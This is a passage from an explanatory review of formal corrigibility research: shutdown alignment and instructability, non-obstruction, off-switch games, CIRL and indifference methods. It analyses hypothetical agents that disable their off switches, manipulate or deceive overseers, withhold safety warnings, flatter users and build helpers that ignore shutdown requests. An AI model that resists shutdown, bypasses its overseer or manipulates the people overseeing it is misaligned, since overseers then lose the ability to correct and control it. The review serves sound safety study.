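Steps 2 and 3 of the proof above show that a shutdown instructable policy is certain to stop whenever the "if" clause is true, so it is also shutdown aligned (Proposition 9). Steps 4 to 6 apply to any shutdown aligned policy, so a policy that is cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial (Proposition 8).

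Step 4 also lets us state the definition more simply. It implies that a policy can satisfy the definition only by making the "if" clause false for all evidence that can occur. A policy is therefore shutdown aligned exactly when it never does worse than shutdown, in expectation, on any evidence the overseer might have.

The standard is still the overseer's evidence, not what the agent knows. The robot that hides gas warnings is shutdown aligned because continuing is worth 0.1 given a blank display. It keeps cooking during leaks it has detected, which one would not expect of an agent that "shuts down when it needs to".

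Manipulate-invert is also shutdown aligned. The chatbot knows that its manipulation reverses the user's request, so it can infer from the request whether the chat is good for the user, and end it if it isn't.

### When stopping at the right time requires listening

Carey and Everitt argue that in some circumstances, an agent can be sure of stopping when it should only if the human gives it an accurate request and it follows that request. According to their Theorem 10, a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four conditions:

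- **No indiscriminate shutdown.** The agent does not stop in every run.
- **Control over shutdown.** The agent stops if it decides to, and only then (D2 = S).
- **Uncertainty.** If the overseer asks for shutdown or is not vigilant, then shutdown might be the better option, as far as the agent can tell.
- **Caution.** E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent has just received a request to stop. Under the uncertainty condition, it cannot rule out that stopping is right. A shutdown aligned agent may not take even a small chance of continuing when it should have stopped, so it has to obey. Now suppose the agent has received no request, but its overseer may have missed something. The overseer's silence doesn't show that all is well, so the agent has to stop here too. It can continue only if it has a vigilant overseer, whose silence is informative.

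The argument depends mainly on the uncertainty condition, which assumes that the agent has no independent way of finding out what is good for the human. Manipulate-invert doesn't meet this condition, because the chatbot can decode the user's request and be sure that continuing is right even when the user says "stop". The assumption also becomes less plausible as agents get better at predicting people. Carey and Everitt expect that a shutdown aligned agent in a real application would infer the human's preferences from earlier interactions and other data. The theorem would not apply to an agent that inferred them with complete confidence.

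There is also a technical problem. The formula for the uncertainty condition is stronger than its description in words. If there is any chance, under the policy, that the overseer lapses or asks for shutdown, the formula requires that whatever the agent observes, there is a positive probability that

E[U | Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H].

But a shutdown-aligned policy makes this inequality false for all evidence that can occur. The two requirements are compatible only if the overseer never lapses and never asks for shutdown, in which case the agent counts as obedient on distribution because it receives no shutdown requests.

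Read literally, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the case it seems designed for. Under respect-obey, where the chatbot leaves the user alone and follows their request, the user asks to stop half the time, and the formula fails. The informal argument still makes sense if one applies the condition to each observation separately and asks whether carrying on would be worse than stopping, but the theorem would have to be restated to support it.

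### What if the human changed their mind?

An agent might serve a person well only because it happens to share their current goals. One way to check whether the person is in control is to ask what would happen if they wanted something else.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed this idea in 2020 under the name non-obstruction. In Turner's version, an AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if the human can achieve each goal at least as well with the system on as with it off. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to get it.

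To test these conjectures, Carey and Everitt first define a policy that "weakly outperforms shutdown" as one for which

E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].

The inequality allows a tie, and Carey keeps it in this form in the thesis. An overseer who always asks for shutdown does exactly as well with an obedient agent as with an imposed shutdown, so under a strict inequality, obedient agents with such an overseer would fail the test.

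The next step is to change the human while keeping the agent's policy fixed. One intervention, g^U, replaces the rule for the human's utility, and another, g^H, replaces the rule for their requests. For example, a user who disliked talking to the chatbot might come to like it and stop asking to end the chat. A policy is **non-obstructive** with respect to a list of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them.

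Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction compares the agent with stopping it partway, whereas Turner's compares it with never having switched it on. Suppose an agent destroys something worth 50 before anyone can react and then behaves perfectly. The loss appears on both sides of Carey and Everitt's inequality, so the agent can still be non-obstructive in their sense. Caution would rule the agent out if it had done nothing to make up for the damage, because stopping it would leave the human at −50.

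Some changes to the human would make the test unfair. The human's goals might change and their attention drop at the same time. Or they might have counted as vigilant only because they liked what the agent was doing and so had no reason to ask for shutdown. If they then came to dislike it and still said nothing, they would no longer count as vigilant, even though the agent had done nothing new.

Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the overseer is still vigilant in every run in which they were vigilant before. Two runs count as the same if all the chance events in the model turn out the same way. This restriction is substantial, because the guarantee does not extend to a less attentive overseer in the future.

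### Why any lapse is too many

Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance.

The first direction of the proof starts with an agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance, and applies some vigilance-preserving change to the human. The human is still vigilant, by the definition of such a change. The agent is still obedient because its response to an imposed request doesn't depend on the rule that would normally produce the request, which the intervention overrides, or on the human's utility, which comes after the shutdown. (The last line of the published derivation gives the probability that the agent obeys as 0 instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Steps 1 to 5 of the earlier proof then apply to the changed human, so the agent weakly outperforms shutdown.

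For the converse, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a hypothetical person it would fail badly.

The first case is an overseer who sometimes lapses. In the chatbot model, the user lapses under manipulate-obey when the chat is bad for them, and the outcome is worth −1. If only the user's values changed, so that a bad chat that continues was worth −1,000, the user would make the same requests and lapse in the same runs, so the change preserves vigilance. Their average would fall from −1/2 to −500. Shutdown would still be worth 0, because the larger loss applies only if the chat continues.

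The same construction works however rare the lapse is. If it happens in one run in a million, a loss of a billion lowers the average by 1,000.

If the overseer is always vigilant but the agent is disobedient, there must be some evidence on which the agent would at least sometimes ignore a shutdown request. We can change the overseer so that they request shutdown on that evidence and suffer a large loss whenever the agent continues after a request. The changed overseer is still vigilant, because an overseer who requests shutdown is vigilant by definition. As the loss grows, the overseer's expected utility falls without limit, while the value of an imposed shutdown stays the same.

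This second construction shows why obedience on distribution isn't enough. The chatbot whose users are all content has never ignored a request, but one of those users may later want the conversation to end.

Carey and Everitt use the theorem to justify demanding vigilance with probability one, and obedience even to requests that never arrive. With anything weaker, they argue, there are worlds in which the human suffers because they failed to control the agent. That is true, but some of those worlds are extravagant, since the theorem allows any values at all. If losses have a ceiling, rare lapses do limited damage. Suppose that the agent is obedient, that the overseer lapses with probability p, and that continuing is never worse than stopping by more than L in any run. The averaging in the earlier proof then gives

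E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}] − pL.

If vigilance lapses once in a million runs and the loss ceiling L is 1,000, the human loses at most 0.001 on average compared with shutdown. The strict requirement is easier to defend for an agent that could cause a catastrophe, because L is then enormous, but it looks excessive for a chatbot that wastes people's time.

Non-obstruction secures two of the three conditions for shutdown instructability, but the theorem does not cover the third, caution. The accounting agent's outcome of −5 is better than the −10 from shutdown, so an agent can be non-obstructive while holding its overseer hostage. Carey and Everitt therefore regard Dennis's conjecture as only partly confirmed.

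### Good results without control

Shutdown alignment doesn't secure non-obstruction, even under changes that preserve vigilance. This is Proposition 15, and manipulate-invert is the counterexample.

If the user no longer cared about the conversation and simply wanted the chatbot to do as they ask, they would get +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't. Manipulate-invert always does the opposite of what they ask, so their utility is −1 in every run. If someone imposes shutdown instead, the chat ends in every run. The user asked for this half the time, so their average utility is 0. The user is still vigilant under manipulate-invert, because the chat ends whenever they don't ask for shutdown. The policy is obstructive because it gives the user less utility than shutdown does.

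Carey and Everitt report these numbers, but they don't follow from the utility function printed in the paper, which sets the user's utility equal to the request, h. Under that function, manipulate-invert and shutdown would tie at 1/2. The version with +1 and −1 matches both the reported results and the description of a human who "just wants to be obeyed".

The policy also fails a more ordinary user, who does not value obedience for its own sake. Suppose the user's values stay the same, but they learn to see through the manipulation and again ask to stop exactly when the chat is bad for them, which makes them vigilant. The chatbot still inverts their requests, so it continues the bad chats and ends the good ones, and their average falls from +1/2 to −1/2. Its earlier success depended on correctly guessing how the user would respond to manipulation. Respect-obey needs no such guess and would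 serve this user as well as the original one.

Carey and Everitt conclude that shutdown instructability preserves human control better than shutdown alignment does. If a restriction on the changes made all shutdown aligned policies non-obstructive, it would also make all shutdown instructable policies non-obstructive, because every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. The reverse does not hold. The extra control requires constant supervision, which shutdown alignment was meant to avoid.

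### The manipulation that remains

Carey and Everitt match obedience to three of the four criteria for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues listed: assisting a shutdown, keeping the shutdown mechanism working so that a request takes effect, and making sure that any agents the AI has created stop too. Vigilance only partly covers the fourth criterion, which bans manipulating or deceiving the programmers.

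Vigilance concerns only the shutdown instruction, so a shutdown instructable agent may still influence the human's mood, preferences, or requests on any other subject. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 20 worth of harm, letting the agent continue is worth 80, and a vigilant overseer has no need to stop it.

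The order of events matters. If the cure and the manipulation would both come after the overseer's decision, shutdown prevents both and is worth 0, so the agent is cautious. If the agent manipulates people first and would deliver the cure later, stopping it in between leaves them at −20, and the agent fails the test of caution. If it delivers the cure first and then manipulates people, stopping it after both leaves them at +80. The agent passes, and would still pass if the manipulation had done 99 units of harm. So when the harm comes before the overseer's decision, a benefit can offset it only if the benefit remains after a shutdown.

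The same accounting applies to an agent that frightens its overseer into vigilance, like the chatbot with its story about hackers.

If the extra computing power would later help the agent escape control, the expected loss belongs in U and lowers the value of letting the agent continue. But the overseer can only ask the agent to shut down entirely, not to keep working on the cure and leave people alone. The comparison with shutdown therefore allows more manipulation the more useful an agent is, whereas the ban Soares and colleagues proposed would apply however much good the agent did.

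## When does an agent have reason to defer to a mistaken or less informed overseer?

Shutdown instructability requires an agent to obey but doesn't give it a reason to. An agent might have a reason if it wants what its overseer wants but isn't sure what that is, because it would then learn something useful from a request to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game between a human and a robot.

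### The off-switch game

The agent is considering an action that is worth U to the overseer. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability for each value that U might take. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The overseer then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

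The agent's goal is to do well for the overseer, so both receive the same payoff.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent waits, a faultless overseer allows the action if it is good and otherwise switches the agent off, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.4 by waiting and not disabling its off switch.

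Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. If the overseer always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the agent's other options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative. The advantage of waiting over the better of the two alternatives is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once. In the example, they are 0.6 and 0.4, so Δ = 0.4.

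Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning appears in a standard theorem about the value of information, which states that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who can use it before choosing. Without a forecast, the walker with the umbrella could expect 5 at best. With a perfect forecast, they would carry the umbrella only on wet days and could expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. In the off-switch game, the overseer's decision serves as the forecast, because the agent can learn from it whether U is positive or negative.

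The argument fails if the overseer's decision is unrelated to U. If lightning strikes the off switch with some fixed probability, for example, waiting is worth a weighted average of U and 0, and the agent can always do at least as well by following its own best guess. So the agent has reason to defer only if it believes that a press of the switch is evidence about what is good for the overseer.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

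Now suppose that the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

At e = 0.4 this equals the 0.2 from acting at once. If the overseer is wrong more than 40% of the time, the agent estimates that it would serve them better by bypassing them.

The threshold depends on how confident the agent is. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. Waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the agent would be wrong to act. The agent therefore defers only to an overseer who is wrong less often than it expects to be. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan won't wait for an overseer who errs 2% of the time.

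The agent's reason to defer also depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. If their only mistake is letting bad actions through, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.4e. This never falls below 0.2, so the agent loses nothing by waiting even if the overseer is asleep and lets everything through. If their only mistake is stopping good actions, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.6e, and the agent does better to bypass them once e exceeds 2/3. This agent therefore has a reason to disable the off switch of an overseer who always asks for shutdown, even though that overseer is vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition. It has no such reason when the overseer is asleep and protects nobody. An agent's willingness to wait is therefore poor evidence that its overseer is vigilant.

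Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which the overseer errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the overseer allows the action is

q(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable overseer. With β = 1, they allow an action worth 2 about 88% of the time, but one worth 0.1 only about 52% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

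Δ = σ² E[q′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

Here q′ is the slope of q, which measures how strongly the overseer's response depends on the value of the action. An override is when the overseer goes against the agent's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if overrides happened at random. The first term is what the agent gains because they are not random. This gain grows with the agent's uncertainty and disappears as the agent becomes certain.

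An agent that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains the same result for a human of limited rationality and a robot with no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The formula correctly implies that the car should not defer to the toddler, but it would imply the same for an adult whom the car wrongly regarded as a poor judge.

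The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on this particular pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

A designer might try to keep the agent deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the agent defers more readily but becomes less useful, because it ignores good evidence about what people want. The loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the overseer is the agent's only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the agent might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

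### Should an agent always obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that obeying even when the agent's own calculation favours acting has a drawback, because a robot that follows every order can never do better than the person giving the orders, and people sometimes order things that are bad for them. A robot with a perfect model of the person's preferences could always do better than a blindly obedient one. The paper concludes that the long-term aim should be robots that decide intelligently when to obey.

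Few models of a person's preferences are perfect, however, and the kind of error affects how much a robot obeys. Milli and colleagues describe preferences in terms of features, the aspects of an outcome that a person cares about. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features is more obedient and still achieves more than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model lacks a feature obeys less than it should, and may do better if it always obeys. For example, a robot that orders meals might consider only taste and price. If its owner has a nut allergy and rejects a cheap and tasty dish, the rejection looks like a mistake because nothing in the robot's model could explain it.

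Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect the problem. If it estimates the person's preferences by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable, it should nearly always obey the first order. A robot that is inclined to disobey that order is probably missing a feature and should become more obedient. This check works only for errors that show up in early orders.

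In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth disputes the general claim that uncertainty secures deference. The comparison with the value of information suggests two ways the claim could fail. First, the theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and some other rules for handling risk lead an agent to turn free information down. Second, even an agent that values information has little use for the overseer's answer if it doubts that the answer will reveal what the overseer really wants. The overseer who errs with probability e is a simple example.

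### When each side knows something the other does not

In the models so far, the overseer has known everything that matters, even if they sometimes chose badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the agent and the overseer separate, incomplete views of the situation. The other assumptions are as favourable as possible. Both sides want the same payoff and understand the rules of the game, the overseer is rational, answering the agent does not reduce the payoff, and the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues then look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

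If the agent's observations add nothing to the overseer's, there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always waits for the overseer's decision. There is one in which it never waits if instead the overseer's observations add nothing to the agent's. The better informed side can make every decision the other side would have made, and sometimes a better one, so letting it decide loses nothing. This holds even if neither side knows everything.

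If the household robot with a gas sensor shared its overseer's payoff, it would cook or switch itself off according to the sensor, and the overseer could not improve on that decision. But the overseer would also be unable to intervene if the robot's sensor or goal turned out to be faulty.

The cases in between, where each side knows something that the other doesn't, are less intuitive. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an agent has a program that will delete some files for its overseer. The overseer's operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only they know which. The program is either legacy code or modern code, and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has the following values:

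| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. An overseer with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and stops the program, while one with version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and lets it run. The agent's expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It can raise this to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. So even an agent that shares the goal of a perfectly rational overseer should sometimes act without asking.

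Garber and colleagues show that an agent does not always defer more to a better informed overseer. Their second example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. The agent again sees only the code type.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, so they can't distinguish 1.0 from 1.1. The two do best if the agent always waits and the overseer allows the program only when they see a 2. The expected payoff is then (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

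Suppose the overseer can now see the full version number. If the agent still waited every time, the overseer would stop the program on version 1.0, where it averages −2, and allow it on the other two, for an expected payoff of (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. The expected payoff is higher if the agent runs code A without asking and waits only for code B. The overseer then knows that any request concerns code B, and stops the program only on version 1.0. The program runs in every case except the one worth −5, so the expected payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

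The overseer has learned more, and the agent now waits in half the cases instead of all of them. By waiting when it has one type of code but not the other, the agent signals which type it has, and an overseer who can see the full version number can use that information.

If the agent can report everything it has observed, there is again a best pair of policies in which the agent always waits, because the overseer then knows at least as much as the agent does. This is not guaranteed when the agent can send only a limited set of messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

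These arrangements require an overseer who works out what the agent's waiting implies. Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who ignores this and judges only by what they see. Giving such an overseer more information can lower the payoff for both sides, so an agent that shares the overseer's goal may have a reason to withhold information for the overseer's benefit.

The agent bypasses the overseer only when doing so raises the overseer's own expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. An agent that disables its off switch to maximise an incomplete measure could do harm that the measure leaves out. Garber and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples may not be typical of real situations and that free feedback is an important assumption. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the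 original game's main results depend on it. In the first example of this section, if getting an answer lowered the payoff by more than 0.4, the agent would act without one.

### The Oversight Game

Real supervision is repeated and takes up people's time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that proposes an action at every step, using a fixed policy from its earlier training. The agent then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the overseer simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The proposal is checked only if the agent asks and the overseer oversees, and the check may replace the proposed action or shut the agent down. If the agent plays, the overseer can't intervene. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an agent submit to oversight voluntarily.

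Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by switching from ask to play in some situation, the human does not lose by it. The theorem has two conditions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that we can write the long-run value V for each side as a shared part Φ plus a private part W that the side's own policy doesn't affect:

V(agent) = Φ + W(agent), where W(agent) depends only on the overseer's policy

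V(human) = Φ + W(human), where W(human) depends only on the agent's policy.

If the agent gains by playing, the gain must come from a rise in Φ, because the agent's private part hasn't changed. The human also benefits from the rise in Φ, but the agent's switch may have changed the human's private part, W(human). The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is therefore that W(human) does not fall when the agent stops asking. Without it, a rise in Φ could give the agent and the human 1 each while the human lost 3 through W(human), leaving the human worse off by 2.

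The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the overseer the same reward. The private parts are then zero, and the theorem becomes almost trivial, since anything better for one is equally better for the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and deducts small amounts for asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, then one such pair uses the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the deductions further on its own without risking safety. Somebody must first specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, which moves much of the difficulty to the designer, and a real person's interests may not match the specified reward.

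The guarantee weakens if the human's and the agent's rewards are only roughly the same. Suppose each differs from a shared reward by at most κ at any step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The human can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 4, which is 400 times κ.

Overman and Bayati also trained language models to play the game, using 144 scenarios, 30 of which were held out for testing. In each, an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services to carry out vague instructions. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. But the "human" overseer was another language model, trained on the same reward as the agent. The scenarios also guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the overseer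 oversaw at a risky point. The experiment shows that two learners can coordinate when checks always work, but it doesn't test how the agent would treat an overseer whose checks sometimes fail.

### Learning what the human wants

The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers someone's goals from their behaviour. In CIRL, the agent also tries to achieve those goals while learning about them. In Carey and Everitt's notation, it chooses the policy that maximises E^π[U], the human's expected utility, without knowing the human's latent values.

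Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning it stops whenever it should, if four conditions hold. The agent must know the human's values by the time it decides whether to stop, and it must be able to control whether it shuts down. The human must never ask for shutdown when continuing would be better. The agent must also know everything the human's request was based on.

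These conditions are demanding, and the first may be impossible to meet even with a human who never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can remain uncertain about a person's goal after watching them make a perfectly rational choice, if the same choice would also have suited a different goal. Suppose a menu has four dishes, one of them vegetarian. A vegetarian always orders that dish, and someone who likes all four equally orders it a quarter of the time. If an assistant initially considers these two kinds of customer equally likely and then sees someone order the vegetarian dish, it should be only 80% sure that they are vegetarian (1 / (1 + 1/4)).

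An agent that can't read the human's values from their behaviour might look for a way to learn them while still manipulating the human. Carey and Everitt's Example 26 describes such an agent. A person's preference is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the agent chooses one of three matching actions. The person reports their preference accurately unless the agent manipulates them, in which case a person who prefers 0 reports 1, one who prefers 1 reports 2, and one who prefers 2 reports 0.

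An agent that knows this rule can decode the report by counting back by one, much as the chatbot did under manipulate-invert. Carey and Everitt compare this person with a second possible person, whom manipulation affects differently. (In the example's text, the second person reports accurately even when manipulated, but the decoding rule given there works only if manipulation shifts their report by two.) An agent that expects the first person but meets the second will decode every report wrongly.

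Carey and Everitt give these results for the human's expected utility:

| Agent's policy | Agent's model of the person is right | Agent's model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then decode the report | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Leave the person alone and follow the report | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A simple set of payoffs accounts for these numbers. Action 0 is shutdown and is worth 0. Actions 1 and 2 are each worth +1 to a person who wants them and −1 to anyone else. An agent that always identifies the preference correctly gets 0, 1 or 1, which averages 2/3. An agent that always misidentifies it shuts down for one of the three preferences and does something unwanted for the other two, which averages −2/3. Manipulation must also bring a small benefit of its own, or the agent would have no reason to manipulate.

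Manipulating is therefore a gamble in which the agent risks losing about 4/3 for a small gain. Carey and Everitt write that the agent will manipulate if it thinks one kind of person is more probable than the other. With the payoffs above, that is true only if the benefit from manipulation is at least 2/3. If the benefit is 0.01 whenever the agent manipulates, the agent has to be more than 99.25% sure of its model before it expects to gain from manipulating. An agent that judges its uncertainty well would usually not manipulate the person. The danger in this example comes from agents that are confident and wrong, and an agent that has learned a lot about people in general may well be confident.

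### When the agent's starting assumptions are wrong

A CIRL agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of values the human might have. The arguments for deference depend on the assumption that this prior is reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where a programmer makes a mistake in specifying the agent's possible reward functions, and the agent then has no incentive to follow a shutdown command.

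In the off-switch game, suppose an action is really worth −1, but a programming error makes the agent consider only the values +1 and +3, with equal probability. It expects 2 from acting at once. If it believes the overseer mistakenly stops 1% of good actions, it expects 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 from waiting, so it disables the switch and acts. Even if the overseer reaches the switch first and asks it to stop, the agent has no reason to obey. It is uncertain only about how good the action is, so in its model every request to stop is a mistake.

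An off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake, so it is a serious weakness if that mistake makes the agent ignore the switch. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. Safety then doesn't depend on getting the whole prior or the whole set of reward functions right. Carey also finds problems with simple ways of adding such a guarantee to an agent that learns values, because the rest of the agent still judges every request by what it believes the human wants. Nayebi's scheme also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences.

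## Does an agent with no reason to influence the overseer keep them vigilant?

An agent that learns what its overseer wants may stop deferring to them once it trusts its own judgement more than theirs. Indifference methods try to avoid this by altering the agent's reward so that the agent gains nothing from making a shutdown request more or less likely. These methods have a large practical advantage, because the designer doesn't need to know what is good for the human. But they also leave the agent with no more reason to inform its overseer than to deceive them.

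### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence that variable and gain utility by doing so. The term comes from *Agent Incentives*, the paper by Everitt and colleagues that also defines causal influence diagrams. "Utility" here means whatever the agent pursues, so for an agent trained on a reward R, it means R, not the human's utility U.

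The shape of a diagram can rule out an incentive to influence the overseer's request. The agent can gain reward by influencing the request only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision to the request and on to the agent's reward. A chatbot rewarded for conversation time has this path, because the way it talks affects whether the user asks to stop, and the request affects how long the chat lasts. If the designers remove the path, the incentive disappears whatever the probabilities and rewards are, but if the path remains, those values determine whether the incentive arises. Carey presents tests of this kind for diagrams with a single decision and shows that they are complete, meaning they rule out an incentive whenever the diagram alone is enough to do so.

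One could therefore call an agent non-manipulative if it has no instrumental control incentive on the overseer's request, without having to list forbidden tactics. However, the causal path through the request is the same whether the agent gains from lies or from honest warnings, so cutting it removes the reason for both. The definition also covers only influence that serves the agent's goal, so an agent that meets it can still change the request as a side effect. Carey's broader term, "impact incentive", covers both useful influence and side effects.

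### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined in *Corrigibility*, pays the agent compensation for being asked to stop. Carey and Everitt write it with two rewards. R^N is the normal reward for the task. R^S is the reward that applies after a shutdown request, and it is −k if the agent fails to stop and 0 if it stops. After a request, the agent receives R^S plus the compensation

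f = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0].

If the overseer lets the agent continue with probability p, its expected reward is

p × E[R^N | H=1] + (1 − p) × (E[R^S | H=0] + f) = E[R^N | H=1].

The probability p drops out. (The last line of the published algorithm adds the compensation to R^N, but the terms cancel only if one adds it to R^S.)

The agent in the earlier example did better by deceiving its programmers, although this lowered the value of its finished task from 10 to 9. With compensation, it gets 10 for working normally, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 9 for deceiving, so it now prefers to work normally.

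The compensation makes the agent indifferent to how often requests come, but not to which cases they come in. Suppose a chatbot harms half of its users and benefits the rest. Those it harms would talk for two hours, perhaps because they find it hard to stop, and the others would talk for one. If the chatbot leaves its users alone, only those who benefit ask to carry on, so E[R^N | H=1] is one hour. If it manipulates them so that their requests are reversed, only those who are harmed ask to carry on, so E[R^N | H=1] is two hours. Half of the users ask to stop in either case, but the chatbot does better by manipulating them because this changes which users the condition H=1 selects.

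### Causal indifference and path-specific objectives

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor in 2016, replaces the condition with an intervention. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E^π[R^N | do(H=1)] + E^π[R^S | do(H=0)].

Both terms set the request by intervention, so nothing the agent does beforehand can affect it. In the chatbot example, do(H=1) makes every user ask to continue. The average conversation then lasts an hour and a half whether or not the chatbot manipulates users, and the chatbot no longer gains by reversing anyone's request.

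The other improvement of causal indifference over utility indifference is that the agent prepares for shutdown. Suppose the agent could build a helper that takes no orders. The helper would raise the agent's normal reward from 10 to 11 but would keep working after a shutdown request. Under utility indifference, the agent compares E[R^N | H=1] for the two plans. This is 10 without the helper and 11 with it, so the agent builds the helper. If a request comes, the helper brings a penalty of k, but the compensation rises by the same amount and cancels it. In effect, the agent plans as if nobody will ever ask it to stop. Under causal indifference, the plan without the helper scores 10 + 0 and the plan with it scores 11 − k, so the agent doesn't build the helper if k is greater than 1. It has a similar reason to look after any equipment that it needs only for shutting down.

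Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, an idea from their 2022 paper with Sebastian Farquhar. Such an objective counts a decision's effects along some paths in the diagram and ignores those along others. Causal indifference ignores the path from D1 to H, so the agent optimises what would follow if the request were drawn from a fixed distribution. Utility indifference is also a path-specific objective, but it always sets the hypothetical request to H=1.

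The method could also apply to a recommendation system that gains clicks by changing its users' opinions. Its designers could score each post by the clicks it would have got if the user's opinions had not changed. The system would then have no reason to change anyone's mind, but some users would still change their minds after reading the posts.

### The price of a warning

If an action affects only the overseer's request, it changes neither term of the causal objective. The agent is then exactly indifferent to taking it, so any disadvantage, however small, determines its choice.

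Suppose a delivery robot knows that its brakes are worn. Letting it go out is worth −5 to its overseer, and shutting it down is worth 0. The overseer doesn't know about the brakes, but would shut the robot down if it told them. Sending a message about the brakes would delay the delivery by a few seconds and reduce the robot's reward under do(H=1) by 0.001. The robot's objective ignores any change the message would make to the overseer's request, so it sends no message. The overseer lets it go out and is therefore not vigilant, since the expected value of continuing under the robot's real policy is −5.

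If sending the message didn't lower the robot's score on its objective, sending it and not sending it would score the same, so the robot might do either. The same is true of a lie that doesn't lower the score.

The agent may also mislead its overseer as a by-product of doing its job well. For example, flattery might make people talk to a chatbot for 61 minutes instead of 60. Under causal indifference, the extra minute still gives the chatbot a good reason to flatter them. If flattery also makes people slower to notice that the conversation is bad for them, the chatbot has reduced their vigilance without any incentive to do so.

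### Example 25

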